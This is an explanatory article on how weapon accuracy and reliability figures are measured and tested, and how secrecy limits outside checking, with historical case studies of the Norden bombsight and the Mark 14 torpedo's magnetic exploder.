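# Secret weapons that were less accurate in combat than promised, and how to check claims about military AI

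## How accuracy is measured and what secrecy does to testing

Armed forces buy weapons partly on accuracy figures, such as how close a bomb lands to its target or how often a missile destroys its target. These figures usually come from the maker or from the military office that runs the programme, and when the weapon is secret, the test records are secret too. Several well-known weapons of the past century entered service on such figures and then did much worse in combat. Companies and governments now quote similar figures for artificial intelligence that picks out targets. Buyers need to know what a figure measures, how many trials it is based on, and whether anyone outside the programme could check it.

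### Circular error probable

For bombs and missiles the usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the shots fall. The aim point is the exact spot the weapon should hit. Webb (2012), in *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, sets out the ideal case. Misses to the left or right are independent of misses long or short, both follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread σ, and the pattern centres on the aim point. The share of shots within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting that share to one half gives CEP = 1.1774σ, and putting the result back into the expression removes σ:

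P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 1,000 feet, the formula gives these shares:

| Distance from the aim point | Share of bombs inside it |
|---|---|
| 100 feet | 0.7% |
| 500 feet | 16% |
| 1,000 feet | 50% |
| 1,820 feet | 90% |
| 3,000 feet | 99.8% |

The top row matters most to a bomber crew. With a CEP of 1,000 feet, fewer than one bomb in a hundred lands on a round building 200 feet across. Halving the CEP to 500 feet raises the share to 2.7%, roughly four times as many. Promoters of the Norden, an American bombsight of the Second World War, spoke of hitting a pickle barrel from high altitude, which would require a CEP of a foot or two.

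Real scatter differs from the ideal pattern, but some differences matter little. Bombs often spread more along the line of flight than across it. Webb simulated 100 million impacts for each of many such elongated patterns, and the circle given by a standard approximate formula still contained very nearly half of them. An offset is more serious. If the crew sets the wrong wind, the bombs can land in a tight group half a mile from the target, and a tester who draws the circle around the centre of the group will report an excellent figure.

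CEP is also a median, so a few wild misses barely change it. If one bomb in ten malfunctions and lands miles away, the CEP for the whole batch rises only from 1,000 feet to about 1,080.

An accuracy figure may also cover only one source of error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, as Webb notes, so a sight that contributes 300 feet and a wind that contributes 400 produce a total error of 500 feet. The maker of the sight can truthfully quote 300 feet, but the crew would still have an error of 400 feet even if the sight were perfect.

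### Kill probability

A missile's seller is more likely to quote a kill probability, the chance that one shot destroys its target under stated conditions. For a kill, the missile has to launch, its seeker has to find and hold the target, the missile has to fly close enough, the fuze has to fire at the right moment, and the warhead has to do enough damage. If any step fails, so does the shot, so the kill probability is the product of the chances of each step succeeding. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study of single-use explosive parts, calculates the reliability of such a system by treating it as a chain with many links. Five steps that each work 90% of the time give 0.9⁵, or 59%. To reach 90% overall, each step has to work about 98% of the time.

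A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon miss, such as jamming, decoys or manoeuvre, and it needs to defeat only one of the five parts. If jamming cuts the seeker's success from 90% to 45%, the kill probability drops from 59% to about 30%, even if the other four parts perform as the maker promised. The seller can also choose which part to start counting from. Leaving out every missile that failed to launch raises the reported kill probability from 59% to 66%.

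### How little a few test shots show

Each live test uses up a weapon, so programmes run few of them. Benedict gives the formula Rⁿ = 1 − confidence for n tests without a failure, where R is the reliability the tester hopes to establish. A missile that works 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and any worse missile has a smaller chance. A tester who sees 29 straight successes can therefore be 95% confident that the missile works at least 90% of the time. Twenty-eight successes fall just short of that confidence, and a single failure raises the requirement to 46 shots.

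A demonstration for officials in which a weapon succeeds five times in a row gives 41% confidence that it is at least 90% reliable. At the 95% confidence level, five successes support a reliability of only about 55%.

Imperfect weapons need even larger samples. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel considered a purchase of 1,000 missiles that were supposed to come within lethal range of the target 80% of the time. To estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence, testers would have to fire about 148 missiles. The panel expected justified opposition to any proposal to use up 15% of the stock this way. Those 148 shots would measure only overall performance, so to learn how the missile does at night, in rain or against jamming, testers would have to divide the shots among those conditions or fire more.

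In a small sample, each disputed shot also has a large effect on the result. The panel describes the scoring conference, a meeting of six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, who decide which apparent failures count and which to exclude as flaws in the test. Exclusions can be proper, since a target drone that crashes on its own is not evidence about the missile. But if one of 30 shots fails, the test gives about 82% confidence that the missile is at least 90% reliable, and excluding that failure raises the confidence to 95%.

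### Developmental and operational tests

The arithmetic above assumes that the test resembles the use. In a developmental test, the maker or programme office checks whether a system meets its specification. In an operational test, ordinary users try the system under conditions close to combat, against an opponent who resists. Congress wrote much of this into Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires "realistic combat conditions" and an assessment of the system's use by "typical military users".

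Until the 1980s each American service largely planned, ran and reported its own operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to the National Research Council, a main reason was that programme staff had an incentive to hold back unfavourable data. The director can report directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the law bars the office from taking responsibility for developmental tests, so it does not evaluate its own work.

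DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* lists what testers should look for, including typical operators and maintainers, equipment representative of the production line, adequate stand-ins for enemy threats, and a test of the whole sequence. Each item removes an advantage that a developmental test may allow, such as a hand-built prototype or a crew of the maker's engineers.

There is some evidence that operational tests reveal problems that earlier tests cannot. For fiscal year 2014, DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 48 programmes that underwent operational tests, of which 15 had no significant problems. About half of the newly discovered effectiveness problems could not have been found earlier, because they appeared only under realistic conditions. When suitability problems, such as poor reliability or training, are also counted, testers encountered 42 problems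 that the programmes already knew about but had not fixed, and 27 new ones.

A bad result doesn't usually stop a purchase either. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) records that half of the 52 major systems that DOT&E reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and that all 52 went on to full-rate production. The 1998 panel knew of only four major programmes in twelve years that, according to many observers, ended largely because they failed operational tests. By the time of those tests, a programme has years of funding and momentum behind it.

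Operational tests also don't fully reproduce combat, because safety rules limit what crews may do and test ranges are often too small or too poorly equipped to imitate a capable enemy. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Field performance, meaning what a system achieves in real use, can be worse than even an honest operational test result.

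### Who can check a secret weapon

The United States sorts classified information into three levels by the harm its release could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. Special access programmes further limit access to their own lists of approved people. Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but the government still keeps it from the public.

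The need-to-know rule probably excludes more critics than classification levels do. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on a competing missile would have the skill and the motive to spot a test that was too easy, but has no official reason to see the results. The crews who will fire the weapon may know its manual thoroughly but never see the test data, so they cannot tell whether a string of misses is their own fault. Legislators with access can read classified results but cannot discuss them in open session or with an outside expert who lacks clearance. Reporters get only the figure that programme officials choose to release.

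The National Research Council's panel ranked the parties to an ordinary weapons purchase by how much information they have and can use. From least to most, they were the public, the news media, legislators, DOT&E, the Pentagon's management, the contractor and the programme staff. The two best-informed parties also have the most to gain from a decision to produce the weapon. Secrecy widens these existing gaps in knowledge.

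Secrecy need not remove every check. DOT&E's oversight criteria explicitly include highly classified programmes, and the office sends Congress a classified assessment of missile defence each year. But for a secret weapon, the independent tester may be the only informed outsider left, in which case outside scrutiny depends heavily on that one office.

The case for secrecy is still serious. If enemy pilots learn that a missile loses track of aircraft that turn hard at low altitude, they will use that maneuver to evade it. Buyers most need to know the conditions under which a weapon fails, but an enemy can use the same information to build a countermeasure. Raymond O'Toole, then acting head of DOT&E, gave this reason in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) for moving part of the office's annual report into a restricted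 version. Congress and the department would still see the details, but the public would not.

The public version that followed left out key information on 22 major programmes. In *Coalition to Pentagon*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a group of organisations objected that the law already let the director put sensitive results in a classified annex. Their argument seems the stronger one, since an annex can protect the dangerous details without hiding the rest. DOT&E reversed the policy a year later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) reports.

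The dispute returned on a larger scale in late July 2026, when the Pentagon removed 25 years of annual test reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* That worry is reasonable for weapons now in service, because facts that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. But the removal came late if the aim was to keep the old reports from an enemy. Anyone interested had had years to save copies, many of the original links still worked, and the watchdog group POGO posted an archive.

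The cuts to the office's staff may matter more. In 2025 the Pentagon reduced DOT&E's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but critics quoted in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) expect costly mistakes. In June 2026 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

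### What a list of failures can show

Armed forces bought or used the weapons compared in the following sections while important facts about them were secret. In each case, someone in authority promised that the weapon would be accurate, and enough evidence has since come out to test the promise. Most of these weapons are well known because they disappointed. The proximity fuze, a closely guarded shell fuze of the Second World War, is included because it worked, which helps check the idea that secrecy alone ruins a weapon.

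Cases picked this way can show how a wrong figure gets through testing and how long it lasts, but not how common wrong figures are. Estimating that requires a count of both successes and failures, and DOT&E keeps something close to one. From fiscal years 2016 to 2024, it rated 89 of 167 systems (53%) as operationally effective. In 2025 it rated 4 of 11 as effective and another four as partly effective, though eleven systems are too few to establish a decline.

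The count doesn't measure accuracy, because it covers radios and trucks as well as missiles, a system that aims well can fail for poor reliability, and the verdicts rest on tests rather than combat. Still, a buyer who knew nothing else about a major American system in those years could sensibly have started by assuming about even odds that it would pass.

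## The Norden bombsight

American bombardiers used the Norden bombsight to aim bombs from high altitude in the Second World War. Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer who had moved to the United States, designed it for the Navy. The Army's air arm (the Air Corps, later the Army Air Forces) adopted it, hoping to destroy individual factories by daylight. Promoters said the sight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel, but over Europe about one bomb in five landed within 1,000 feet of the aim point.

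### How the sight worked

A falling bomb keeps moving forward, so the bombardier has to release it well before the target. Correll (2008), in *Daylight Precision Bombing*, repeats an example from the historian Stephen McFarland. A B-17 bomber flying at 160 mph and 23,000 feet releases its bomb 8,875 feet short of the target, and the bomb falls for 38 seconds. If the crew misjudges the speed by 2 mph and the altitude by 25 feet, the bomb misses by 115 feet.

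Speed was the hard part. An airspeed gauge shows how fast an aircraft moves through the air, but the landing point depends on speed over the ground, which the wind changes. Crews with older sights used a stopwatch or estimated the wind. Norden's sight measured ground speed during the bombing run itself. Drapeau, in a history of the sight for the Warfare History Network, describes the procedure, which went roughly like this:

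1. The bombardier levelled a gyroscope by watching two bubbles, like those in a carpenter's level. The gyroscope then held the telescope's view steady while the aircraft pitched and rolled. A second gyroscope tracked the heading.
2. The bombardier entered the altitude, which determines how long the bomb falls, and the trail, which is how far air resistance makes the bomb lag behind the aircraft. The altitude setting controlled the speed of a spinning disk, and the trail setting moved a roller across it.
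3. The disk and roller drove a mirror in the telescope, which turned just fast enough to cancel the apparent motion of the ground. If the target crept away from the crosshairs, the speed setting was wrong. The bombardier turned a knob until the target stood still, and the mechanical computer then held the correct ground speed.
4. The bombardier removed sideways drift in a similar way. The sight passed these corrections to the autopilot, which turned the aircraft, so in effect the bombardier flew the plane during the run.
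5. As the aircraft approached, an indicator moved towards the dropping angle, the angle between straight down and the line to the target at the moment of release. When the two matched, the sight released the bombs. At 200 mph, a person who reacted half a second late would have added about 150 feet to the miss.

The Norden bombsight measured the effect of the wind on the aircraft, but the bomb then fell through about four miles of air where the wind could be quite different.

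### The pickle barrel and the pre-war tests

Nobody knows for certain who first claimed that the Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. Correll suspects Theodore Barth, Norden's business partner and the company's president. In 1940 Barth said the firm did not regard a 15-foot square as "a very difficult target to hit from an altitude of 30,000 feet". *The enigma of the Norden Bombsight* (Kratzer, 2012) reports that Army Air Forces information officers also spread the pickle-barrel claim. Norwalk Historical Society's *A Legendary Military Secret* recounts that the company rented Madison Square Garden and, between circus acts, dropped a wooden bomb into a barrel, from which a pickle popped out.

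The Air Corps had reasons to promote the Norden bombsight. Tremblay (2009), in *Deconstructing the myth of the Norden Bombsight*, argues that the sight gave the Air Corps an institutional purpose and helped it win public support, because precise bombing seemed a more humane way to fight.

The Navy's specification for the sight contradicts Barth's claim. Gates's *The Norden Bombsight and the U.S. Naval Proving Ground* gives this as 2.5 mils, an average miss of 2.5 feet for every 1,000 feet of altitude, or 75 feet from 30,000 feet. A sight that met the specification exactly would have put about one bomb in a hundred inside a 15-foot square from that height. The writer Don Sherman, quoted by the Museum of Aviation, pointed out that the sight's 20-power telescope couldn't even show a pickle barrel from 30,000 feet.

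The Navy's testing was thorough for its purpose. In 1925, testers at its proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia, dropped 18 bombs from 3,000 feet with an early model, the Mark XI. The centre of the group was only 9 feet short of the target but 187 feet to the right. When the Mark XV, the model used in the war, arrived in 1931, testers there sent back 33 pages of deficiencies and suggested fixes. In a trial that October, the new sight still scored direct hits with 50% of its bombs, against 23% for the Mark XI. Linking the sight to an automatic flight control later improved accuracy by 30% in smooth air and 39% in rough air.

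Histories often quote a pre-war CEP of either 75 or 150 feet. The 75-foot figure goes back to a 1995 article by Sherman in *Air & Space* and refers to 80 bomb runs in the Navy's early trials of the Mark XV. The 150-foot figure is double that, so someone may have mistaken the circle's diameter for its radius. *Once top-secret WWII bombsights see light of day* (Bergquist, 2010) gives a third figure, a 100-foot circle from 20,000 feet, and attributes it to the manufacturer's tests under ideal conditions.

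Public demonstrations went well. At Fort Benning, Georgia, in April 1939, four B-17s aimed 12 bombs at a 600-by-105-foot outline of a battleship, and ten hit. But only four aircraft were aiming, so the test was smaller than the number of bombs suggests.

Ordinary bombardiers were much less accurate, even in peacetime. In 1940 they missed by an average of 400 feet from an altitude of 15,000 feet, according to Correll. In wartime training, students had to keep their average miss within 230 feet from 12,000 feet to advance, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*. Dividing each miss by the altitude makes these figures comparable. The table includes both average misses and CEPs, but the two differ by only about 6% in the ideal pattern.

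| What the figure describes | Miss (feet) | Altitude (feet) | Miss per 1,000 feet of altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy specification | 50 | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Sights made in 1944, error of the sight alone | 280 | 20,000 | 14 |
| Limit for student bombardiers | 230 | 12,000 | 19 |
| Average Air Corps bombardier, 1940 | 400 | 15,000 | 27 |
| Combat error assumed in the 1942 war plan | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
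| Combat over Europe, whole war | about 1,760 | about 21,000 | about 84 |

The Air Corps' own practice scores from 1940, before the United States entered the war, showed that the average bombardier missed by more than ten times the distance the specification allowed. Combat then roughly tripled that error.

### What the programme cost

The usual figure for the Norden's total cost is $1.1 billion. Gates says this paid for 89,890 sights, 81,537 for the Army Air Forces and 8,353 for the Navy. Smithsonian magazine's *Norden Bombsight* gives the same total cost but rounds the number of sights to 90,000.

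The $1.1 billion comes to about $12,200 a sight, but Drapeau puts the typical unit price in 1944 at about $7,500. At that price, the whole production run would have cost about $670 million. Early handmade sights, spare parts, factories and autopilot equipment could account for the other $430 million or so. The $1.1 billion is therefore plausible as the cost of the whole programme, which is also how Drapeau describes a total of "more than $1 billion". In a TED talk transcribed on Amara, the writer Malcolm Gladwell says that the military spent $1.5 billion "developing" the sight, which mistakenly makes the cost of the whole programme sound like the cost of inventing it.

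The project was very large even by the lower estimates. In *America's Pursuit of Precision Bombing, 1910-1945*, McFarland ranks it as the country's most expensive secret programme before the Manhattan Project.

### Secrecy and the theft of the plans

Student bombardiers swore an oath to protect the sight's secrets "if need be, with my life itself". Armed guards carried the upper part of the sight from a vault to the aircraft before each mission and back afterwards. If a bomber came down in enemy territory, the bombardier had orders to destroy the sight. The orders originally called for a pistol, and later for an incendiary device that melted the sight.

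The military lowered the sight's official classification from secret to confidential in the mid-1930s, then to restricted, the lowest level, in 1941 or 1942 (accounts differ). According to the Museum of Aviation, the Army still treated it as if it were top secret. The public first saw one on display in November 1944.

By then Germany had known about the design for years. Hermann Lang, who worked at the Norden company, passed drawings to German intelligence in 1937 or 1938. The University of Houston's *Norden's Bombsight* says he received $3,000, while Drapeau gives $1,500. The FBI arrested Lang in 1941 along with other members of a spy ring. A court sentenced him to 18 years for espionage and a concurrent two-year term, which may be why some accounts say 20. He was deported in 1950, still claiming to be innocent.

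Sources disagree about whether Germany used the plans. Smithsonian magazine says the Germans copied the design, but Drapeau and the University of Houston both say they never used it. The second account seems more likely. Germany's own sight, the Lotfernrohr 7, had gyroscopes and tracked the target in a similar way, but it was simpler to operate and its layout looked more like that of a sight from Sperry, Norden's American rival. The similarities to the Norden aren't strong evidence of copying, since several countries were working on the same problem.

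According to Correll, the Soviet Union also stole a Norden sight in 1940, couldn't work out how to use it and gave it to Germany, then its ally. German troops later recovered many more from crashed bombers. In 1944 the United States gave the Soviets 100 patrol aircraft with Norden sights and a training package.

### The combat record

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official study of what the bombing had achieved, examined several hundred German plants, cities and areas after Germany surrendered. It found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aim point. The monthly figure peaked at 70% in February 1945.

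Other counts cover the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that under 15% of bombs fell within the circle in October 1942 and over 60% in October 1944. Correll gives 16% for 1943 and 31.8% for the force's whole record. The last column below gives the CEP that each percentage would imply under the ideal formula.

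| Bombs counted | Share within 1,000 feet | Implied CEP (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth Air Force, October 1942 | under 15% | over 2,060 |
| Eighth Air Force, 1943 | 16% | about 1,990 |
| Precision targets in Europe, whole war | about 20% | about 1,760 |
| Eighth Air Force, whole war | 31.8% | about 1,350 |
| Eighth Air Force, October 1944 | over 60% | under 870 |
| Best month, February 1945 | 70% | about 760 |

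These numbers don't all agree. The difference between 20% and 31.8% probably comes from different choices about which raids to count. An Air & Space Forces Magazine history of wartime operations research gives 41.5% for visually aimed bombs in October 1944, well below the 60% in the bombardier's account. Correll also reports an average error of 1,200 feet for 1943, but a CEP of 1,200 feet would put 38% of the bombs inside the circle, not 16%. Perhaps whoever calculated the average left out the wildest misses. Despite these discrepancies, the figures show clearly enough that accuracy was very poor at first and improved a great deal, but did not come near the specification even in the best month.

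Counting a bomb within 1,000 feet of the target as a success was generous, because a 500-pound bomb, the standard size for precision raids after 1943, had a lethal radius of only 60 to 90 feet. In October 1943 the Eighth Air Force sent more than 250 B-17s against the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight* records that one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target. The force lost 60 bombers and 600 airmen, and had to return to the target later.

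### Why the bombs missed

The Bombing Survey listed the main causes, and most of them had little to do with the quality of the sight.

Weather was the most obvious problem. The bombardier had to see the target through the telescope to cancel the drift, and cloud covered much of Germany for much of the year. Crews could bomb through cloud with radar or radio aids, but when they used only these aids, about 5% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the target. German smoke screens and industrial haze also hid targets on cloudless days.

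Anti-aircraft fire pushed crews to spend as little time as possible over the target, and a shorter straight run left the bombardier less time to steady the crosshairs. It also gave crews a reason to fly high, where the same small error in angle or speed produces a larger miss. Some pilots swerved to avoid the shells, which upset the aim and, British analysts concluded, did nothing to protect the aircraft.

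Bombers had to fly in tight formations so that their gunners could defend one another against enemy fighters. A formation couldn't put all its bombs on one point, because the bombs landed spread out much as the aircraft were. WW2 Weapons' *Bombing accuracy* reports that, compared with formations nine aircraft wide, those six wide were only about 10% more accurate, while those three wide were 45% more accurate.

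The last cause was training. Before the war, the Air Corps trained a few crews to a high standard on target ranges, and the Survey traced the pickle-barrel claims to their results. The Air Corps then needed tens of thousands more. The wartime schools trained over 45,000 bombardiers, and a student had to drop only about 100 practice bombs, over seven missions, before moving on. Students practiced without enemy fire and from about half the altitude they would use over Germany.

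Over Japan, bombers above 25,000 feet met a jet stream that the sight's designers hadn't allowed for. It could add as much as 250 mph to a bomber's ground speed, making the plane too fast for the sight to compensate. The Twentieth Air Force, which flew those missions, dropped 31% of its bombs within 1,000 feet. That was close to the Eighth's record, although the Twentieth bombed from 4,500 feet lower on average.

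### The 1942 war plan

Two war plans show fairly well whether any of this misled the people who planned the bombing. For the first, in 1941, planners used data from practice bombing to calculate that a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. They concluded that they would need about 220 bombers to be 90% sure of destroying it, so they clearly did not believe the pickle-barrel claim.

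The second plan, the U.S. Army Air Forces' *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, used results from the first American raids over occupied Europe. Average errors on those raids ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. After considering both the wide misses and the bombs that fell close, the planners expected half the bombs to land within 1,000 feet of the target, about 1.5 times the error in target practice.

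The planners then worked out how many bombs each target needed. At a power station at Goldenberg, they most wanted to hit the turbine house. They assigned 1,728 bombs to the plant, in 432 releases of four, and expected 19 of them (1.1%) to hit the turbine house. Another 245 would hit other parts of the plant, and the rest would miss. The planners aimed for a 90% chance of getting at least the hits they wanted, and they added 15% to the force to allow for aircraft shot down or lost.

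The method was sound, but the answer depended heavily on the 1,000 feet. When a target is small compared with the scatter, the expected number of hits falls with the square of the CEP. The Survey's 20% implies a CEP of about 1,760 feet, so the expected hits drop to

19 × (1,000 / 1,760)² ≈ 6.

The planners would have needed about 5,400 bombs, three times the original 1,728, to get back to 19 hits. If the bombers had to rely on radar or radio aids alone, with 5% of bombs landing within 1,000 feet, 1,728 bombs would have produced one or two hits.

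The planners admitted that there had been too few raids to measure accuracy precisely. They expected it to improve, because the group that had flown the raids was poorly trained and its bombardiers had little practice. This was reasonable, and accuracy did improve over the next two years, but the planners had overestimated how accurate the bombing already was. The Eighth Air Force was not yet collecting accuracy data systematically, and when analysts began to do so, the figure for October 1942 implied a CEP more than twice what the planners had assumed.

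### How the Eighth Air Force improved

The analysts, mostly civilians, included mathematicians, physicists and lawyers. They reached England in late October 1942. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force* explains that they first had to invent a way to record where bombs fell and calculate accuracy. They used photographs from cameras that ran automatically during the bomb run. For the first time, commanders could compare different bomber groups and tactics.

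The analysts' best-known result supported an idea of Colonel Curtis LeMay, who commanded one of the groups. LeMay had introduced a tighter formation to protect against fighters, but it kept the bombardiers from each aiming for themselves. So he put the best bombardier in the lead aircraft and had everyone else drop when the leader did. This went against normal practice, and many officers doubted it. The analysts had independently suspected that it would help, and their data from LeMay's missions showed that it did. The method became standard throughout the Eighth Air Force.

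The analysts were only partly responsible for the rise from under 15% to over 60% in two years. By 1944 long-range fighters were escorting the bombers and had nearly destroyed the German fighter force, and by 1945 the bombers were flying much lower. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but the improvement came from tactics, measurement and weaker opposition, while the bombsight stayed basically the same.

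The quality of new Norden sights fell as factories switched to mass production. In late 1944, between 75% and 80% of them failed to meet the specification, while the Eighth Air Force was approaching its best results.

The strongest point in the sight's defence is that most of the bombing error came from other sources. Gates puts the error of a 1944 sight alone at 14 mils, or 280 feet from 20,000 feet. Drapeau gives the same 280 feet, but only for the substandard batches, so the typical sight may have been better. Because independent errors add as squares, a total error of 1,760 feet with 280 from the sight leaves about 1,740 for everything else. Perfect sights would therefore have reduced the typical miss in Europe by roughly 20 feet.

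The calculation assumes that the sight was working. A frozen or badly levelled sight could send bombs much further off target, and such failures did happen in unheated bombers. But it's hard to blame the poor overall accuracy on the sight. Smithsonian magazine comments that the Norden did no better in combat than similar foreign sights, which fits this view because foreign crews faced the same clouds and guns. Even the bombardier over Hiroshima, who picked out the aim point from 12 miles away, missed it by 800 feet with a Norden.

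Gates argues more broadly that the bombing succeeded regardless, because it stopped German oil production and destroyed a fifth of the country's war production in the last 16 months of the war. Even if those figures are right, they describe what 7.5 million bombs achieved and don't show that the bombs were accurate.

### How much did secrecy contribute?

Secrecy made the sight harder to maintain. Drapeau says the handling rules made efficient repair almost impossible, and the military eventually relaxed the classification partly for that reason. The sight needed a lot of maintenance because it had more than 2,000 parts and its electric motors shed carbon dust into the bearings. But even if secrecy caused the whole difference between the 50 feet in the specification and the 280 feet of a 1944 sight, which is surely too much, it would have accounted for only about 20 feet of the typical 1,760-foot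 miss in combat.

Secrecy may have done more damage to production. In 1928 the Army general in charge of buying aircraft equipment didn't recognise a reference to Norden's sight, because the Navy had kept it so quiet. The Army later had to buy its sights through the Navy, which took more than it used, and the resulting shortage lasted until late 1943. Rivalry between the services explains at least as much of this as secrecy does, since the Navy kept control long after the sight had become famous.

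Secrecy most clearly affected what the public believed. People knew the sight existed, but hardly anyone outside the services could see how it performed. Barth could talk about hitting 15-foot squares while bombs dropped in practice missed by an average of 400 feet. Bombardiers who knew better had sworn not to discuss the sight, so, as the Museum of Aviation puts it, "no myths could be dispelled".

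The planners had the practice scores and used them. They made their own mistake, the 1,000-foot error, because they had too few raids to study and nobody had measured those raids properly. They would have had the same problem if the bombsight had not been secret. The Germans gained no obvious advantage from Lang's drawings, since smoke, guns and fighters would have worked just as well against a bombsight they knew nothing about.

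## The Mark 14 torpedo and the proximity fuze

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. It carried a secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, that used magnetism to set off the warhead underneath a ship without the torpedo touching it. The proximity fuze did a similar job in the air, using radio waves to explode an anti-aircraft shell near its target. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the fleet's weapons, sponsored both. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic exploder after 18 months of war because it failed so often, but the fuze made each shell from a ship's 5-inch guns roughly three times as effective.

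### How the magnetic exploder worked

A torpedo that explodes against a ship's side makes a hole, but the ship may survive, especially a warship with armour or extra outer compartments to absorb the blast. Designers instead wanted the explosion a few feet below the keel, the beam that runs along the bottom of the hull. According to Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the blast lifts the water and the hull, both then fall, and the keel breaks. A ship with a broken keel can split in two, so the Navy hoped to sink each ship with a single torpedo.

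The Bureau started the project in 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. The finished exploder weighed about 90 pounds and worked like this:

1. Water rushing past the torpedo turned a small impeller, which drove a generator. Over the first 450 yards it also moved the detonator into place, so that the warhead couldn't explode next to its own submarine.
2. A coil of wire around a metal rod sensed the Earth's magnetic field. A steel hull distorts that field, so the voltage in the coil changed as the torpedo passed under a ship.
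3. Vacuum tubes amplified the change and sent current to an electromagnet, which moved a lever and released a spring.
4. The spring drove two firing pins upwards into a percussion cap. The cap set off a small charge, which set off the warhead.

If the torpedo struck the hull instead, the jolt released the same spring, so the exploder also worked as an ordinary contact pistol. Charles Lockwood, the admiral who later commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, called it a "Rube Goldberg" device with five or six things that might go wrong.

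The magnetic part also worked better in some places than in others. In a history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, Milford explains that the coil responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the Earth's field points steeply downwards, the sharpest change comes almost directly below the keel, which is where the torpedo should explode. Near the magnetic equator the field is nearly level, and an exploder that works well further north may hardly work at all. Most of the tests took place at the same magnetic latitude as Newport, where the field slopes at about 60 degrees.

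### Keeping it from the crews

The Bureau feared that an enemy who learned of the Mark 6 exploder would develop countermeasures or redesign ships' hulls. Its official history (Rowland and Boyd, 1953, on ibiblio) describes the precautions. The fleet received the Mark 5, a dummy that was identical except for the magnetic part, and didn't know that the Mark 6 existed. Workers at Newport had only a vague idea of what they were making, while a small group assembled and tested the exploder in seclusion. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the Navy wrote a service manual but, for security, locked it in a safe instead of printing it.

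In the summer of 1941 the Bureau began training selected officers and issued a limited number of exploders, too late for the fleet to test them properly before the war.

The secrecy gained little. Britain, Germany and Italy all developed their own magnetic exploders before the war, and Japan lacked one only because its navy thought them impractical. American crews regularly fired practice torpedoes underneath target ships. If those torpedoes had carried the Mark 6, the Navy would have tested it many times at almost no extra cost.

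### Two live shots

In May 1926 the Newport station fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an obsolete submarine, the *L-8*. According to Blazich, the first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the target in two. Rowland and Boyd report only the success and say it came on the first shot. Blazich's account is more likely, because the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes an official photograph of the torpedo that passed under the *L-8* without sinking it.

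One success in two shots is almost no evidence of how reliable the exploder was. An exploder that worked only 1.3% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of at least one success in two shots, since 1 − (1 − 0.013)² ≈ 0.025, and one that worked 98.7% of the time would have the same chance of at least one failure. The result is therefore consistent with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. The Navy also fired older, slower Mark 10 torpedoes in these tests, so it didn't test the exploder in the torpedo that would carry it in combat.

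The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target until the war, mainly because torpedoes were expensive. Each cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and testers wanted them back. For practice they replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, adds that an upward-looking camera took the place of the magnetic sensor. If the camera showed that the torpedo had gone under the target, the testers recorded a success, even though they had not tested whether the exploder would have fired.

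### Running too deep

When American submarines went to war in December 1941, attacks that should have succeeded began to fail. On 24 December the *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit none of them, although it fired the last four from a textbook position. The Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the captains, because the torpedoes had worked in peacetime. The Navy removed several captains for supposed incompetence or timidity, some perhaps unfairly.

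One cause was that the torpedoes ran about 10 feet deeper than their crews had set them. The Mark 14's depth mechanism relied on water pressure measured near the tail, but water flowing over a moving torpedo exerts a different pressure from still water at the same depth. Milford calculates that at 45 knots, the extra pressure on the nose is equivalent to 88 feet of depth. Near the tail, the pressure is lower than in still water, so the mechanism responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down. A pressure drop there only about a tenth as large as the increase at the nose would account for the whole 10 feet.

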